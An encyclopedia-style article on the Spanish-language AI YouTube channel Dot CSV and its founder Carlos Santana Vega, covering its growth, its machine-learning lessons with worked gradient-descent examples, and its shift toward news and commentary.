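# Dot CSV: the founding, growth and changing focus of a Spanish-language AI channel

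## How Dot CSV began in 2017 and how large it became

Dot CSV is a Spanish-language YouTube channel about artificial intelligence (AI). Carlos Santana Vega, a computer engineer from Gran Canaria in Spain's Canary Islands, started it in 2017 and still presents it. It had more than 900,000 followers in October 2026. Santana began by explaining machine learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and has since added news and his views on where the field is going. Most of what is known about the channel's history comes from interviews with Santana and from Spanish universities and newspapers.

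### The founder and the name

Santana was born in 1992 and earned a degree in computer engineering and business administration at the university in Las Palmas, the island's capital, and a master's in data science at the University of Helsinki, according to Górriz's interview *Carlos Santana (DotCSV)* (2026) for the newspaper Castellón Plaza. Data science means extracting useful information from large amounts of data. In a May 2022 interview with Jot Down Kids, a Spanish publication for young readers, Santana gave the example of a data scientist who searches a football team's logs of every player movement to find the plays most likely to win a match.

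The channel's name comes from the same line of work. Data often comes in CSV (comma-separated values) files, which are plain-text tables with names ending in ".csv", pronounced "dot CSV" in English. The letters are also the initials of Carlos Santana Vega, who told Jot Down Kids that the coincidence was too good to pass up.

He had the idea for an AI channel some years before he made one. By his account, he wanted to share the subject with everybody in an enjoyable way, but could not bring himself to start and dropped the idea. He returned to it in the summer of 2017 because AI was booming and more and more people wanted to learn about it.

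That boom was then about five years old. In the same interview, Santana traced it to a competition that the researcher Fei-Fei Li organised in the early 2010s, when companies and universities had little interest in AI. Li's team had collected an enormous number of images and challenged other teams to write programs that could classify them. One team entered a neural network (explained below) and beat the rest by a wide margin, after which AI drew money and attention. ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to the general public, came out five years after Santana began making videos.

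All of this is Santana's recollection from about five years later, and he gives a season but no exact day. Later in the interview, he revealed that an AI had written his answer to question three. The founding story is his answer to question two, so by that numbering he wrote it himself. Górriz separately gives the year as 2017.

Górriz also reports that Santana opened the channel with a statement of purpose that was still on its profile in October 2026. In translation, it offers outreach on AI "so that you understand how the next industrial revolution works". It does not mention news. Santana seems to have run the channel himself for a long time. In 2022 he talked about the software he used to edit his videos, and said that a project on which he set his own limits easily took more hours than it should.

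### What the channel set out to explain

Artificial intelligence is the ability of machines to do things that people associate with intelligence. Santana gave much the same definition in both interviews. It is broad because it doesn't specify how the machine acquired the ability. In the interview with Górriz, he used the example of recognising a face. A programmer can write rules that describe a face, such as two eyes at about the same height, a nose between and below them, and a mouth under the nose. These rules fail once somebody turns their head or puts a hand over their mouth. Machine learning is the part of AI in which a machine learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. For faces, the programmer collects many pictures, some with faces and some without, and the machine learns the patterns that distinguish the two groups.

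A neural network is a machine learning model made of many simple connected units. It receives a picture as a list of numbers for the colours of its pixels. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it, weighting each by the strength of its connection, and passes on the result. The final output is a guess, such as whether the picture shows a face. Training compares these guesses with the right answers and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the errors. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, each working on the results of the one before. In a network trained on images, early layers usually learn to respond to edges and later ones to larger shapes, such as an eye.

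Santana told Górriz that deep learning set off the current revolution, and that people call it the AI revolution by taking the part for the whole. He added that "machine learning" now sounded archaic to him, like "big data", which once suggested the future and now suggested 2016. Early Dot CSV videos may well have "machine learning" in their titles where recent ones have "AI", but the different wording alone does not show that the subject changed.

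### Subscribers

The most recent count, which Górriz published on 19 October 2026, is more than 900,000 followers on the channel. No count shows that Dot CSV has passed a million.

One earlier figure comes from Universitat Jaume I (UJI), a public university in Castellón, which compiled a list of science communicators and their audiences on each platform. The list, *Comunicadores de ciencia en diferentes plataformas* (2024), gives Dot CSV 636,000 YouTube subscribers. It is undated, but its web address points to May 2024, so the count comes from that month or earlier. The count cannot be older than 2021, because UJI noted that the channel's Facebook page had been inactive since that year. Three other channels' counts have an extra digit by mistake, but Dot CSV's does not.

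| Date | YouTube subscribers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2017 | Channel begins | Jot Down Kids |
| Between 2021 and May 2024 | 636,000 | UJI |
| 19 October 2026 | More than 900,000 | Górriz |

The channel gained more than 264,000 subscribers between the two counts. No known source gives the date when it passed 100,000 or 500,000. Because the middle figure is only loosely dated, it is impossible to tell when Dot CSV grew fastest, or whether the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought a rush of new subscribers.

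Santana's largest following was on YouTube, where his audience was more than seven times the size of his Twitter following, the next largest. UJI lists him with 87,556 followers on Twitter, 42,781 on Instagram, 31,826 on the live-streaming site Twitch and 1,939 on LinkedIn. Adding these figures together would presumably count many people more than once, since they followed him on several platforms.

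### How far the word "leading" fits

Dot CSV is big among Spanish-language science channels, but much smaller than the largest. It had the tenth-most subscribers of the 46 YouTube channels on UJI's list, which includes only channels the university selected. Jaime Altozano, who makes videos about music, had 3.11 million subscribers, the physics channel Quantum Fracture had 3.01 million, and the mathematics channel Derivando had 1.35 million. Rocío Vidal's channel, La gata de Schrödinger, had 590,000, slightly fewer than Dot CSV.

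AI is a narrower field, and the best available comparison within it is with Jon Hernández, a Spanish communicator who interviews researchers and business people about AI. Hadad (2026), in *Los riesgos de la IA y el futuro del empleo*, an article for the Argentine news site Infobae, put Hernández's YouTube channel at more than 800,000 subscribers on 13 November 2026. The count for Dot CSV was made less than four weeks earlier, so the two can be compared. Dot CSV was probably ahead, but the size of its lead is less clear because both counts are given as "more than" a round number. If each writer rounded down to the nearest hundred thousand, the gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 200,000.

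Hernández's channel opened in 2023 and passed 800,000 subscribers in less than four years, while Dot CSV took about nine years to pass 900,000. Santana had been making videos for more than five years before ChatGPT brought AI a mass audience, and Hernández started just after that. Dot CSV's early start evidently did not prevent a newer channel from growing to a similar size. This comparison covers only two channels, and a third Spanish-language AI channel may be larger than either.

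Views would make a useful second measure, but no dated total for Dot CSV has surfaced.

Descriptions of Santana by others support calling Dot CSV a leading Spanish-language AI channel, but they don't show that it is the leading one. In 2022 Jot Down Kids called him one of the best-known communicators of AI on YouTube in Spanish. The University of Murcia (2026), in *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*, called him one of the biggest communicators of AI in Spanish. Both had reason to be generous, since Jot Down Kids had just interviewed him and the university had just hosted his talk. Hadad used similar terms for Hernández, Santana's nearest known rival, describing him as one of the most followed voices on AI in Spanish and telling him during the interview that he was one of the region's biggest communicators on the subject.

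Invitations are somewhat better evidence, because an organiser who picks the wrong speaker risks an empty hall. The talk at Murcia, on 12 November 2026, was the main event of a day that drew more than 300 students and people working in technology. Mobile World Capital Barcelona, a foundation that promotes digital technology, organised the day with the help of Spain's ministry for digital transformation, and the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI took part in the opening. Two months earlier, Santana had joined a live podcast recording for the fifteenth anniversary of Cuatroochenta, a technology company in Castellón. Górriz notes that he had been the podcast's first guest five years before, when ChatGPT did not exist. So Santana was known as an explainer of AI, at least among Spanish technology firms, before the wave of public interest and before Hernández had a channel.

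Those invitations, the flattering descriptions and UJI's list all came from Spain, but most Spanish speakers live in Latin America. Hadad's praise of Hernández in an Argentine outlet is only one example and does not show that Dot CSV is less known there. Still, the case that Santana is a leading voice is much stronger for Spain than for the Spanish-speaking world as a whole.

The subscriber count cannot settle that point because it does not break the audience down by country. It also does not separate current viewers from former ones, since a subscription stays in place until the user cancels it. Someone who subscribed in 2018 to learn how a neural network works and has not returned since counts toward the 900,000 just as a person who watches every new video does.

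Pilar Sánchez, who heads YouTube's work with top creators and agencies, told the trade outlet PRODU (2025) that a view may not show whether a person liked a video, so the platform also looks at watch time, likes and shares. Good figures of that kind for Dot CSV would be strong evidence of how many subscribers still watch, but much weaker evidence of whether those viewers can now explain what a neural network does, which was the purpose Santana gave the channel in 2017. That would require testing the viewers, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

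## How the channel explains machine learning

Santana covers simpler ideas in several lessons before reaching neural networks. A lesson here means a video made mainly to explain how a technique works. Six of the introductory lessons have entries on Video Highlight, a website that reproduces Santana's own description of each video alongside a machine-generated summary.

### From a map of the terms to a neural network

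One of Santana's lessons explains how the field's main terms relate to each other. He wrote in its description that he had chosen important concepts that people often confuse. According to Video Highlight's *¿Qué es el Machine Learning?¿Y Deep Learning?*, these include AI, machine learning, neural networks, deep learning and big data. Santana treats robotics, language processing and speech synthesis as branches of AI, and puts machine learning at the core because it connects with all of them. He also distinguishes imitation from understanding, since an engineer can program a robotic arm's movements without making the arm intelligent. The lesson's publication date is unknown.

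Under that text Santana listed what he called basic technology for YouTube: an MSI laptop, a Canon EOS 750D camera with three lenses, a Blue Yeti microphone, an LED lamp and a strip of coloured lights. He wrote that he included only equipment he really recommended, and that he would earn a commission on purchases through his Amazon links. He also linked to his accounts on Facebook, Twitch, Twitter and Instagram, and to Patreon, a site where followers pay creators directly. Four of the other five lessons have the same list. Commissions and Patreon gave him at least two possible sources of income besides advertising, but there are no figures for either.

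Another lesson with little mathematics covers supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, people give the machine examples with the right answers. Santana starts with numbers and their doubles, from which an algorithm can learn to double a number it has not seen. He then moves to emails marked as spam or not spam, and to Instagram galleries labelled by whether their owners had depression. In unsupervised learning, the machine gets no answers and looks for similarities in the data.

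Santana's most surprising example in this lesson is arithmetic with faces. A network that has learned to represent faces as numbers can subtract a man without glasses from a man with glasses, add a woman without glasses, and get a woman with glasses. Video Highlight's *¿Qué es el Aprendizaje Supervisado y No Supervisado?* reverses the subtraction, which is a good reason not to trust the automatic summaries on fine detail. Santana treats the algorithm as a black box here and promises to explain the mathematics later.

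The mathematics begins with linear regression, which he introduces as the first model to study. In his example, recounted in Video Highlight's *Regresión Lineal y Mínimos Cuadrados Ordinarios*, an AI researcher looking for a home in Boston collects average prices by neighbourhood: $20,000 for six rooms, $28,000 for seven and $35,000 for eight. The researcher draws a line through the points and uses it to estimate the price of a home in a neighbourhood that averages 6.5 rooms.

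Santana then replaces the hand-drawn line with a calculation. He measures how far each real price is from the line, squares these distances and averages them. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. The best line has the lowest average. For these three neighbourhoods, that line rises by $7,500 per room and gives a price of about $23,900 for 6.5 rooms. He goes well beyond what the story needs, adding other factors such as crime, arranging the data in a matrix (a grid of numbers) and deriving a formula that finds the best line directly.

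The description of this lesson includes two corrections, for which Santana thanked someone called ProGallo. At 4:55 the matrix on screen lacked its first column of ones, and W should have been transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The column of ones lets the line start at any height. Without it, the predicted price of a home with no rooms would have to be zero. Santana asked viewers to report other errors in the comments. In the next lesson he corrected a missing accent at 5:40.

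That next lesson covers gradient descent, a method that reduces a model's error step by step. It is useful for the many other models where a direct formula is inefficient or unavailable. Santana compares it to looking for the lowest point of a hilly landscape without a map. Video Highlight's *¿Qué es el Descenso del Gradiente?* describes the procedure as checking the slope underfoot, moving in the steepest downward direction, and repeating. The walker may end up in a valley that is not the lowest one. Santana also linked to an interactive page where viewers could try his last example.

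He introduces neural networks only after that, building them from what viewers have already learned. In the first part of Video Highlight's *¿Qué es una Red Neuronal?*, a single neuron does the same calculation as linear regression, adding a number called the bias to the weighted sum of its inputs. With suitable weights and bias, its output is positive only when both inputs are on. But a single neuron can separate two groups only with a straight line, so it fails when no such line exists.

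Adding neurons solves this, but as Santana explains in the second part, chaining straight-line calculations produces just another straight-line calculation. For instance, doubling a number, adding one and tripling the result is the same as multiplying it by six and adding three. A network of such neurons would be no more capable than one of them. So each neuron passes its result through an activation function, which bends the line. One common type, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. According to Video Highlight's *¿Qué es una Red Neuronal?*, Santana ends with a battle scene in which several neurons together draw a curved boundary between the good side and the bad.

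This is a short but real introductory course. Viewers can follow the stories without much mathematics, but they need algebra and some idea of derivatives to follow the calculations, and the matrix formula is harder still. None of the six summaries mentions code on screen, although an automatic summary could easily omit it. In a 2022 interview with Santana, Jot Down Kids wrote that people could learn to program AI from the channel, so other videos may well include code. Santana recommended starting with Scratch, a programming language for beginners, to learn the logic, and then moving on to Python.

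### Derivatives and an extra hour of study

In the same interview, Santana gave his fullest explanation of why derivatives matter. He began with the student who asks what they are for. He thinks that student is frustrated at having to learn a tool without being told its purpose, when they could be reading, seeing friends or playing Minecraft. So he gave two uses, programming the jumps in a video game such as Fortnite and training AI, before defining a derivative as a tool for finding how one quantity changes as the things it depends on change. His everyday example was a student who wants to know how much their final grade will rise if they study mathematics for one more hour each day.

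He also puts the purpose first in the regression lesson, where the search for a home comes before any formula. He does not always use this order. In the gradient descent lesson, he explains error functions before the hills, and in 2026 he gave Górriz the definition of machine learning before the example of recognising a face.

Santana used no numbers in the AI half of his answer to Jot Down Kids. The following example, which is not his, shows what the derivative does in training. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, *w*, and predicts 2*w*. The right answer is 6, so the squared error is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1, the model predicts 2, which is 4 too low, and the squared error is 16.

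The derivative of this error is 4(2*w* − 6), which equals −16 at *w* = 1. The minus sign means that increasing *w* reduces the error, and the 16 means that a very small increase in *w* reduces the error by about 16 times as much. For example, increasing *w* by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.16.

*El método del gradiente descendente* (2024) calculates the next value of *w* by multiplying the derivative by a learning rate and subtracting the result from the current value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new *w* is 1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6. The prediction is now 5.2, and the error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. The derivative is now only −3.2, so the next step is smaller, taking *w* to 2.92 and the error to about 0.03. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, where the error is zero.

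The learning rate makes a large difference even in a model this small:

| Learning rate | *w* after one step from 1 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.16 | 13.54 |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.64 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 5.8 | 31.36 |

At a learning rate of 0.25, *w* jumps back and forth between 5 and 1 forever. At 0.3, the error grows with every step. Santana warns in the gradient descent lesson that a rate that is too low wastes time and one that is too high can keep the algorithm from ever settling.

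The study analogy conveys the central idea that a derivative connects a change in something you control to a change in something you care about, and that its sign shows whether to do more or less of it. But a student wants a higher grade, while training is meant to lower the error, so the rule subtracts the derivative. An hour is also a big change, and a derivative is reliable only for small ones. In the example, a slope of −16 suggests that raising *w* by one unit would remove the error, but an error of 4 remains. Similarly, the fifth extra hour of study will probably help less than the first.

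The analogy also has no repeated steps and only one quantity to adjust, whereas a large neural network can have billions. Somebody who knew only the analogy would understand why derivatives are useful in AI but couldn't explain how training works. The gradient descent lesson fills most of these gaps by covering the error, the repetition, the learning rate and models with several parameters.

### The forger and the police officer

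When Jot Down Kids asked how to program an AI that learns to paint, Santana reversed the order and explained the technique before the comparison. He said there were several ways to do it and picked one of the most popular, generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN has two competing neural networks. The generator produces images, and the discriminator judges whether an image is real or fake.

He then compared the generator to a thief who forges banknotes and the discriminator to a police officer who tries to detect them. When the officer gets better at spotting fakes, the forger has to make better ones, which forces the officer to improve again. The comparison explains well why both networks improve during training and why nobody has to grade the generator's output by hand.

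The forger analogy explains less well how the generator learns. A forger whose note fails learns little more than that it failed, but a GAN's training program uses derivatives to calculate how changes to the picture would have made the discriminator more likely to accept it, and adjusts the generator's connections accordingly. Santana also simplified when he said that the programmer gives famous paintings to the network that generates images. In a standard GAN, only the discriminator receives them, and the generator learns indirectly what paintings look like, through the discriminator's output.

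Santana called GANs one of the most powerful tools ever developed for making artificial images. By the time of the interview, in May 2022, the field was already moving from GANs to diffusion models. OpenAI had announced one, DALL-E 2, a month earlier, and another, Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download, came out that August. To train a diffusion model, programmers add random noise to pictures and have a neural network learn to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step. Diffusion has since become the standard technique for image generators, though some newer ones build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model (a neural network trained to produce text) builds a sentence.

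The analogy of the forger and the police officer no longer describes how most AI images are made. Santana's explanation of derivatives still applies, because diffusion models also learn by reducing an error in small steps. The lessons on regression, gradient descent and neurons also remain relevant, since their mathematics does not depend on which design is popular.

### The answer that an AI wrote

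Santana also let readers experience something before he explained it. To introduce bias, he asked readers of Jot Down Kids to picture a person with twenty years' experience in chest surgery who saves a patient after a seven-hour operation. He then pointed out that most people would probably have imagined a man, though he had not mentioned the surgeon's sex. He explained that AI can pick up the same habit from human data, and gave the example of Google Translate, which used to make doctors male and nurses female when translating from English into Spanish.

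The AI-written answer to question three was a bolder trick. Santana revealed it just after predicting that machines would write text nobody could tell from a person's. He invited readers to go back to the question, which he said was in italics, and asked whether they had noticed.

The third question is whether people already live surrounded by AI. The answer mentions Siri, Alexa and Google Translate, as well as medicine, transport, agriculture and the economy. According to the answer, AI also chooses what people see on Spotify, Netflix and YouTube, and there will be more of it in the future. The answer is fairly general, which made it a safe one to have a machine write.

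He did not name the model, or say how many attempts it took or whether he edited the result. He could have picked the best of many drafts, so the result is a weak test of machine writing. It worked better as a demonstration, because in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT, many readers had probably never knowingly read a paragraph by an AI. Santana said in the interview that nothing in AI had amazed him more than its command of language, which in about a year had gone from barely joining five words to writing paragraph after paragraph.

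## The move towards news and commentary

The lessons on regression and neurons could have appeared in almost any month, whereas a news video mainly reports a recent release, paper or event. Commentary is Santana's opinion on what a development means or where it will lead, and it can appear in both lessons and news videos. Saying that Dot CSV has moved from teaching to news and commentary therefore means both that lessons now make up a smaller share of the videos and that Santana gives his opinion more often than he used to, whatever the video is about.

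### Sorting the videos

Sorting video titles from 2017–2019, 2020–2022 and 2023–2026 into lessons and news would test the claim about lessons. A video would count as a lesson if Santana would have had a reason to make it even if nothing had just happened in AI, and as news otherwise. But the published summaries of his videos can't be used for this count because they leave out the upload dates. Even the early lessons are hard to date. Video Highlight reproduces the description of one, in which Santana lists a Google Pixel 2 XL among his gadgets. That phone went on sale in October 2017, but he could have added it to the description long after he published the video.

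The best evidence of when the channel moved towards commentary is a May 2022 interview in Jot Down Kids, which introduced Dot CSV as a channel where Santana analyses the latest trends in AI and explains them simply. The interviewer also asked about a video in which he had predicted that the next great revolution would come in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He was therefore publishing commentary at least six months before ChatGPT came out and largely confirmed his prediction.

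He may have been doing so from the start. In his 2017 statement of purpose for the channel, as reported by Górriz, he offered to explain "the next industrial revolution", already assuming that AI would be one.

The date of the first Data Coffee episode could show how early Santana began covering news on the channel. In this series of informal talks, he discussed AI news, an algorithm or an opinion article. A first episode from 2017 or 2018 would mean that he was covering all three soon after the channel began, but no dated record of it has been found. Any count of news videos and lessons would have to classify each episode separately, because talks about algorithms are usually lessons, while those about new releases are news videos.

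### A history of AI that ended in a forecast

One long video, whose title translates as "Past, Present and Future of AI: From Deep Learning 1.0 to Google Gemini!", is hard to classify because Santana both teaches and makes predictions in it. He discusses Gemini as a coming project, so the video dates from between May 2023, when Google announced the model, and December 2023, when Google released it.

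According to ChatTube's *The Evolution of AI*, a machine-generated summary, Santana divides the recent history of AI into three stages. In Deep Learning 1.0, people label examples by hand and a network learns one task from them. Engineers later reduced the labelling by adapting a network already trained for one task to a new one.

In Deep Learning 2.0, the computer makes its own exercises from unlabelled data. For example, a program can hide a word in a sentence and have the network guess it, so nobody has to write the right answer. Models trained this way on huge amounts of data can handle many tasks. Santana's examples include OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He thought developers could take this stage further by training new models on the output of existing ones, or by building multimodal models, which work with several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound.

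Deep Learning 3.0 relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to how well they work. Santana's example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go without studying human games, made by Google's AI company DeepMind. He also discusses robots that practise in a simulation before moving in the real world.

Up to this point, most of the video is a lesson. But the numbering is partly commentary, because the stages are not in chronological order. DeepMind presented AlphaZero in 2017, three years before OpenAI presented GPT-3. By calling reinforcement learning "3.0", Santana was predicting that it would matter most next. He suggested that Gemini might begin the transition, and that AI seemed to be heading towards general intelligence, the ability to handle many kinds of task.

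He was right about the direction but wrong about Gemini, whose first version was a multimodal language model and so belonged to his second stage. Reinforcement learning became central to language models in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained with it to reason through problems step by step. Reinforcement learning did not replace the earlier method, since o1 had first learned from large amounts of text.

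Under the rule above, the video is probably a lesson, although someone sorting by title alone would probably have called it news. According to ChatTube, the main discussion of Gemini comes almost 21 minutes into a video of at least 26 minutes. Santana could have explained nearly everything before that without any announcement from Google.

### News with a lesson inside

Santana's video on GPT-4o is easier to classify, because he made it in response to OpenAI's announcement of the model on 13 May 2024. But he took at least three days to finish it, since he also discusses Chameleon, a model that Meta described in a paper on 16 May.

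According to Video Highlight's *GPT4o*, he explains that the model takes in and produces sound itself. OpenAI's earlier voice assistant used one model to turn speech into text, another to write a reply and a third to read it aloud. This was slow, and the speaker's tone was lost at the first step. A single model can answer faster, tell speakers apart and change its own tone.

He then explains how one network can handle both words and pictures. A program converts everything into tokens, which are small pieces of data. The network predicts the next token from those before it, adds it to the sequence and repeats. If the tokens stand for parts of an image, the result is a picture, which the model can place in the middle of a paragraph. Santana compares this with diffusion, which produces an image starting from noise.

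This is real teaching, but it has a weakness that the early lessons did not. Anyone can check the formula for a regression line, but OpenAI kept the design of GPT-4o secret, so Santana used Chameleon as a possible guide to how it worked. A viewer could understand Chameleon well and still be wrong about GPT-4o. People who explain news about commercial models often have to make this kind of guess.

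Santana also included commentary in the description, writing that the model would make the world "change a little more" and that OpenAI was betting on multimodality for its future models, including GPT-5. The description opens with a discount code for Hostinger, a web-hosting company, and ends by calling Dot CSV part of Scenio, a science outreach network. The same line about Scenio appears in the descriptions of the early lessons. He may have copied it from one description to the next, but he was still presenting the channel as science outreach in 2024.

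The older material also remained in use. There's AI For That's *DeepCSV*, an entry in a directory of AI tools, describes a chatbot that Santana built to answer questions from the channel's videos. It is a custom version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI first let users make in November 2023. The entry gives four examples of what people can ask about:

- how a convolutional neural network works, which is a lesson
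- the importance of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins
- Dot CSV's views on the future of work, which are commentary
- a summary of the video on the past, present and future of AI

The channel seems to have added news and opinion to its lessons rather than abandoned teaching, though four examples are far too few to establish this.

### The second channel

At the end of the history video, according to ChatTube's summary, Santana announced a secondary YouTube channel where he would try out AI tools and post more frequent updates. The summary is not fully reliable, because its claim that Deep Learning 2.0 depends on labelled data contradicts its earlier account. It also doesn't give the new channel's name.

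One of two candidates for the second channel Santana announced in 2023 is NotCSV. He links to it as his secondary channel in the description of the GPT-4o video, which Video Highlight reproduces, so he had a second channel by 2024. But it may not be the one he announced. The link uses an old type of custom address that YouTube stopped giving to new channels around the end of 2022, which suggests that NotCSV already existed when he made the announcement.

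The other candidate is Dot CSV Lab. WakameTube's *Understanding CSV Files*, a page of YouTube search results, lists one of the channel's videos among spreadsheet tutorials, presumably because of the name. The 17-minute video shows how to turn on a new voice model with GPT 5.5, so it was made after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A channel for trying out tools would publish this kind of video, which makes Dot CSV Lab the more likely match. The main argument against it is that Santana did not link to it under the GPT-4o video. No known statement by Santana gives the new channel's name and opening date.

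The Lab video also fits none of the usual categories. It teaches viewers where to find a setting, information that may be useless after the next update, but it is not a lesson in the sense used so far because it does not explain how a technique works. If Santana publishes most of his tool guides and quick updates on a separate channel, counting only Dot CSV's videos would understate how far his work as a whole has moved towards current events.

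### Possible reasons for the change

Santana does not seem to have explained publicly why the channel changed. His reported plan for the second channel comes closest to an explanation, since it suggests he wanted to post more often than on Dot CSV. In 2022 he told Jot Down Kids that the channel was very demanding, and two years later he still credited himself as the editor of the GPT-4o video. Neither remark explains why he chose news over more lessons.

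Santana was already covering trends and making forecasts by May 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so ChatGPT cannot explain the beginning of the change, though it could well have sped it up. Millions of people who had never wondered how a neural network works now had an AI product on their phones, and many of them probably cared more about what it could do and whether it threatened their jobs than how it worked. Companies also began releasing major models much more often, which gave any AI channel more to report.

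A less obvious reason is that an introductory course ends. Once Santana had explained gradient descent well, he had little reason to explain it again, because new viewers could still watch the old video. News has to be replaced every week, so the share of lessons would tend to fall over nine years even if he enjoyed teaching as much as ever.

### What Santana has said about AI since 2022

Santana's forecasts in the Jot Down Kids interview were mostly about language, the AI ability that had surprised him most. He expected people to control software by talking to it, and imagined telling his video-editing software to cut ten seconds or turn up a track. He also thought close relationships between people and machines would soon follow, as in the film *Her*, whose main character falls in love with a voice assistant. Both predictions have held up well. He was more careful about quantum computing,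 saying nobody knew whether it would speed up AI.

He also called conscious AI quite improbable, though he added that he was used to AI surprising him. He thought progress so far had not brought machines any closer to consciousness, because intelligence and consciousness are very different things. The better models of later years therefore do not refute his view by themselves. He also asked how anyone would know if a machine had become conscious.

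In 2022 he described AI as good at narrow tasks but not generally intelligent. A system trained to tell cats from dogs, for example, could not sort dragons from dinosaurs. A human brain can learn a language, cook and solve the day's Wordle, and he said researchers were working towards that versatility. By the 2023 history video, he apparently thought the field was heading towards general intelligence.

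In November 2025 Santana was a guest on the podcast of DaSCI, a research institute run by several Andalusian universities. DaSCI recorded the episode at the Third Andalusian Artificial Intelligence Congress. Santana and the hosts discussed whether investors had put too much money into AI, whether an "AI winter" (a period when funding and interest collapse) would follow, and which human abilities AI would weaken or strengthen. DaSCI's *AI, Beyond the Hype* (2025) lists these subjects but not his answers.

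In 2023 Santana had forecast that reinforcement learning would be the next stage, and two years later the discussion had turned to its limits. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, for instance by running code to see whether it passes its tests. It is much harder to score a novel, or to tell today whether the design of a large program will still be easy to maintain in five years. DaSCI presented such problems as the next obstacle to AI's progress.

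The podcast also discussed why, in DaSCI's wording, the European Union's AI Act had become obsolete in the face of generative AI. Santana may or may not agree with that claim. It is open to dispute because, although the European Commission proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT, legislators added rules for general-purpose models before adopting it in 2024.

These subjects are very different from derivatives. At least six of the 19 questions that Jot Down Kids asked in 2022 called for an explanation of a term or technique, while none of the five main subjects that DaSCI lists does. But interviewers choose their questions, and a publication for young readers has a different audience from a research congress. In 2026 Górriz began by asking about the difference between AI and machine learning, which Jot Down Kids had also asked about. Santana now found the term "machine learning" dated,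 but he was still willing to explain it.

In his next answer to Górriz, he said that humans are quite limited at predicting the future but good at adapting, and that they quickly turn a novelty into part of daily life. He thinks this is why many people do not notice how fast AI is developing. If the pace of recent years continues, he said, the world will change enormously. This prediction is subject to the limits he described, and whether the pace would continue was one of the things in question on the podcast a year earlier.

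Santana has been clearer about the benefits of AI than about its risks. The headline of Górriz's interview quotes him as saying that AI will make technology much friendlier and more accessible. He told Jot Down Kids that people had to consider the threats of any disruptive technology as well as its opportunities, and that everyone working in AI should accept a well-defined ethical framework. The only harm he described in detail was bias, which he said AI learns from human data and then helps to perpetuate.

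His remedy for bias was weaker than his diagnosis. He recommended designing algorithms neutrally, without outside influence, and testing their effects on people. But a neutrally designed algorithm will still learn any bias in its data. In his own example, Google Translate improved because Google intervened and made it offer both the masculine and feminine forms of "doctor". His suggestion of testing is more useful, since tests can reveal unintended bias.

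The 2025 podcast covered other risks, including the possibility that no one will be able to detect deepfakes (realistic fake images, videos or recordings) once freely available models can make them. His answers are not available, so it is unclear how serious he considers these risks. No published criticism of his views on AI has been found.

He returned to hype in a talk in Murcia on 12 November 2026, whose title translates as "The future of AI: beyond the hype". According to *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves*, he reviewed the recent history of systems that generate images, video, music and text, then discussed the technology's possible future and its effects on society. He encouraged the audience to get past their first amazement and separate current promises from what AI can do. The university's account does not list the promises he thought were empty.
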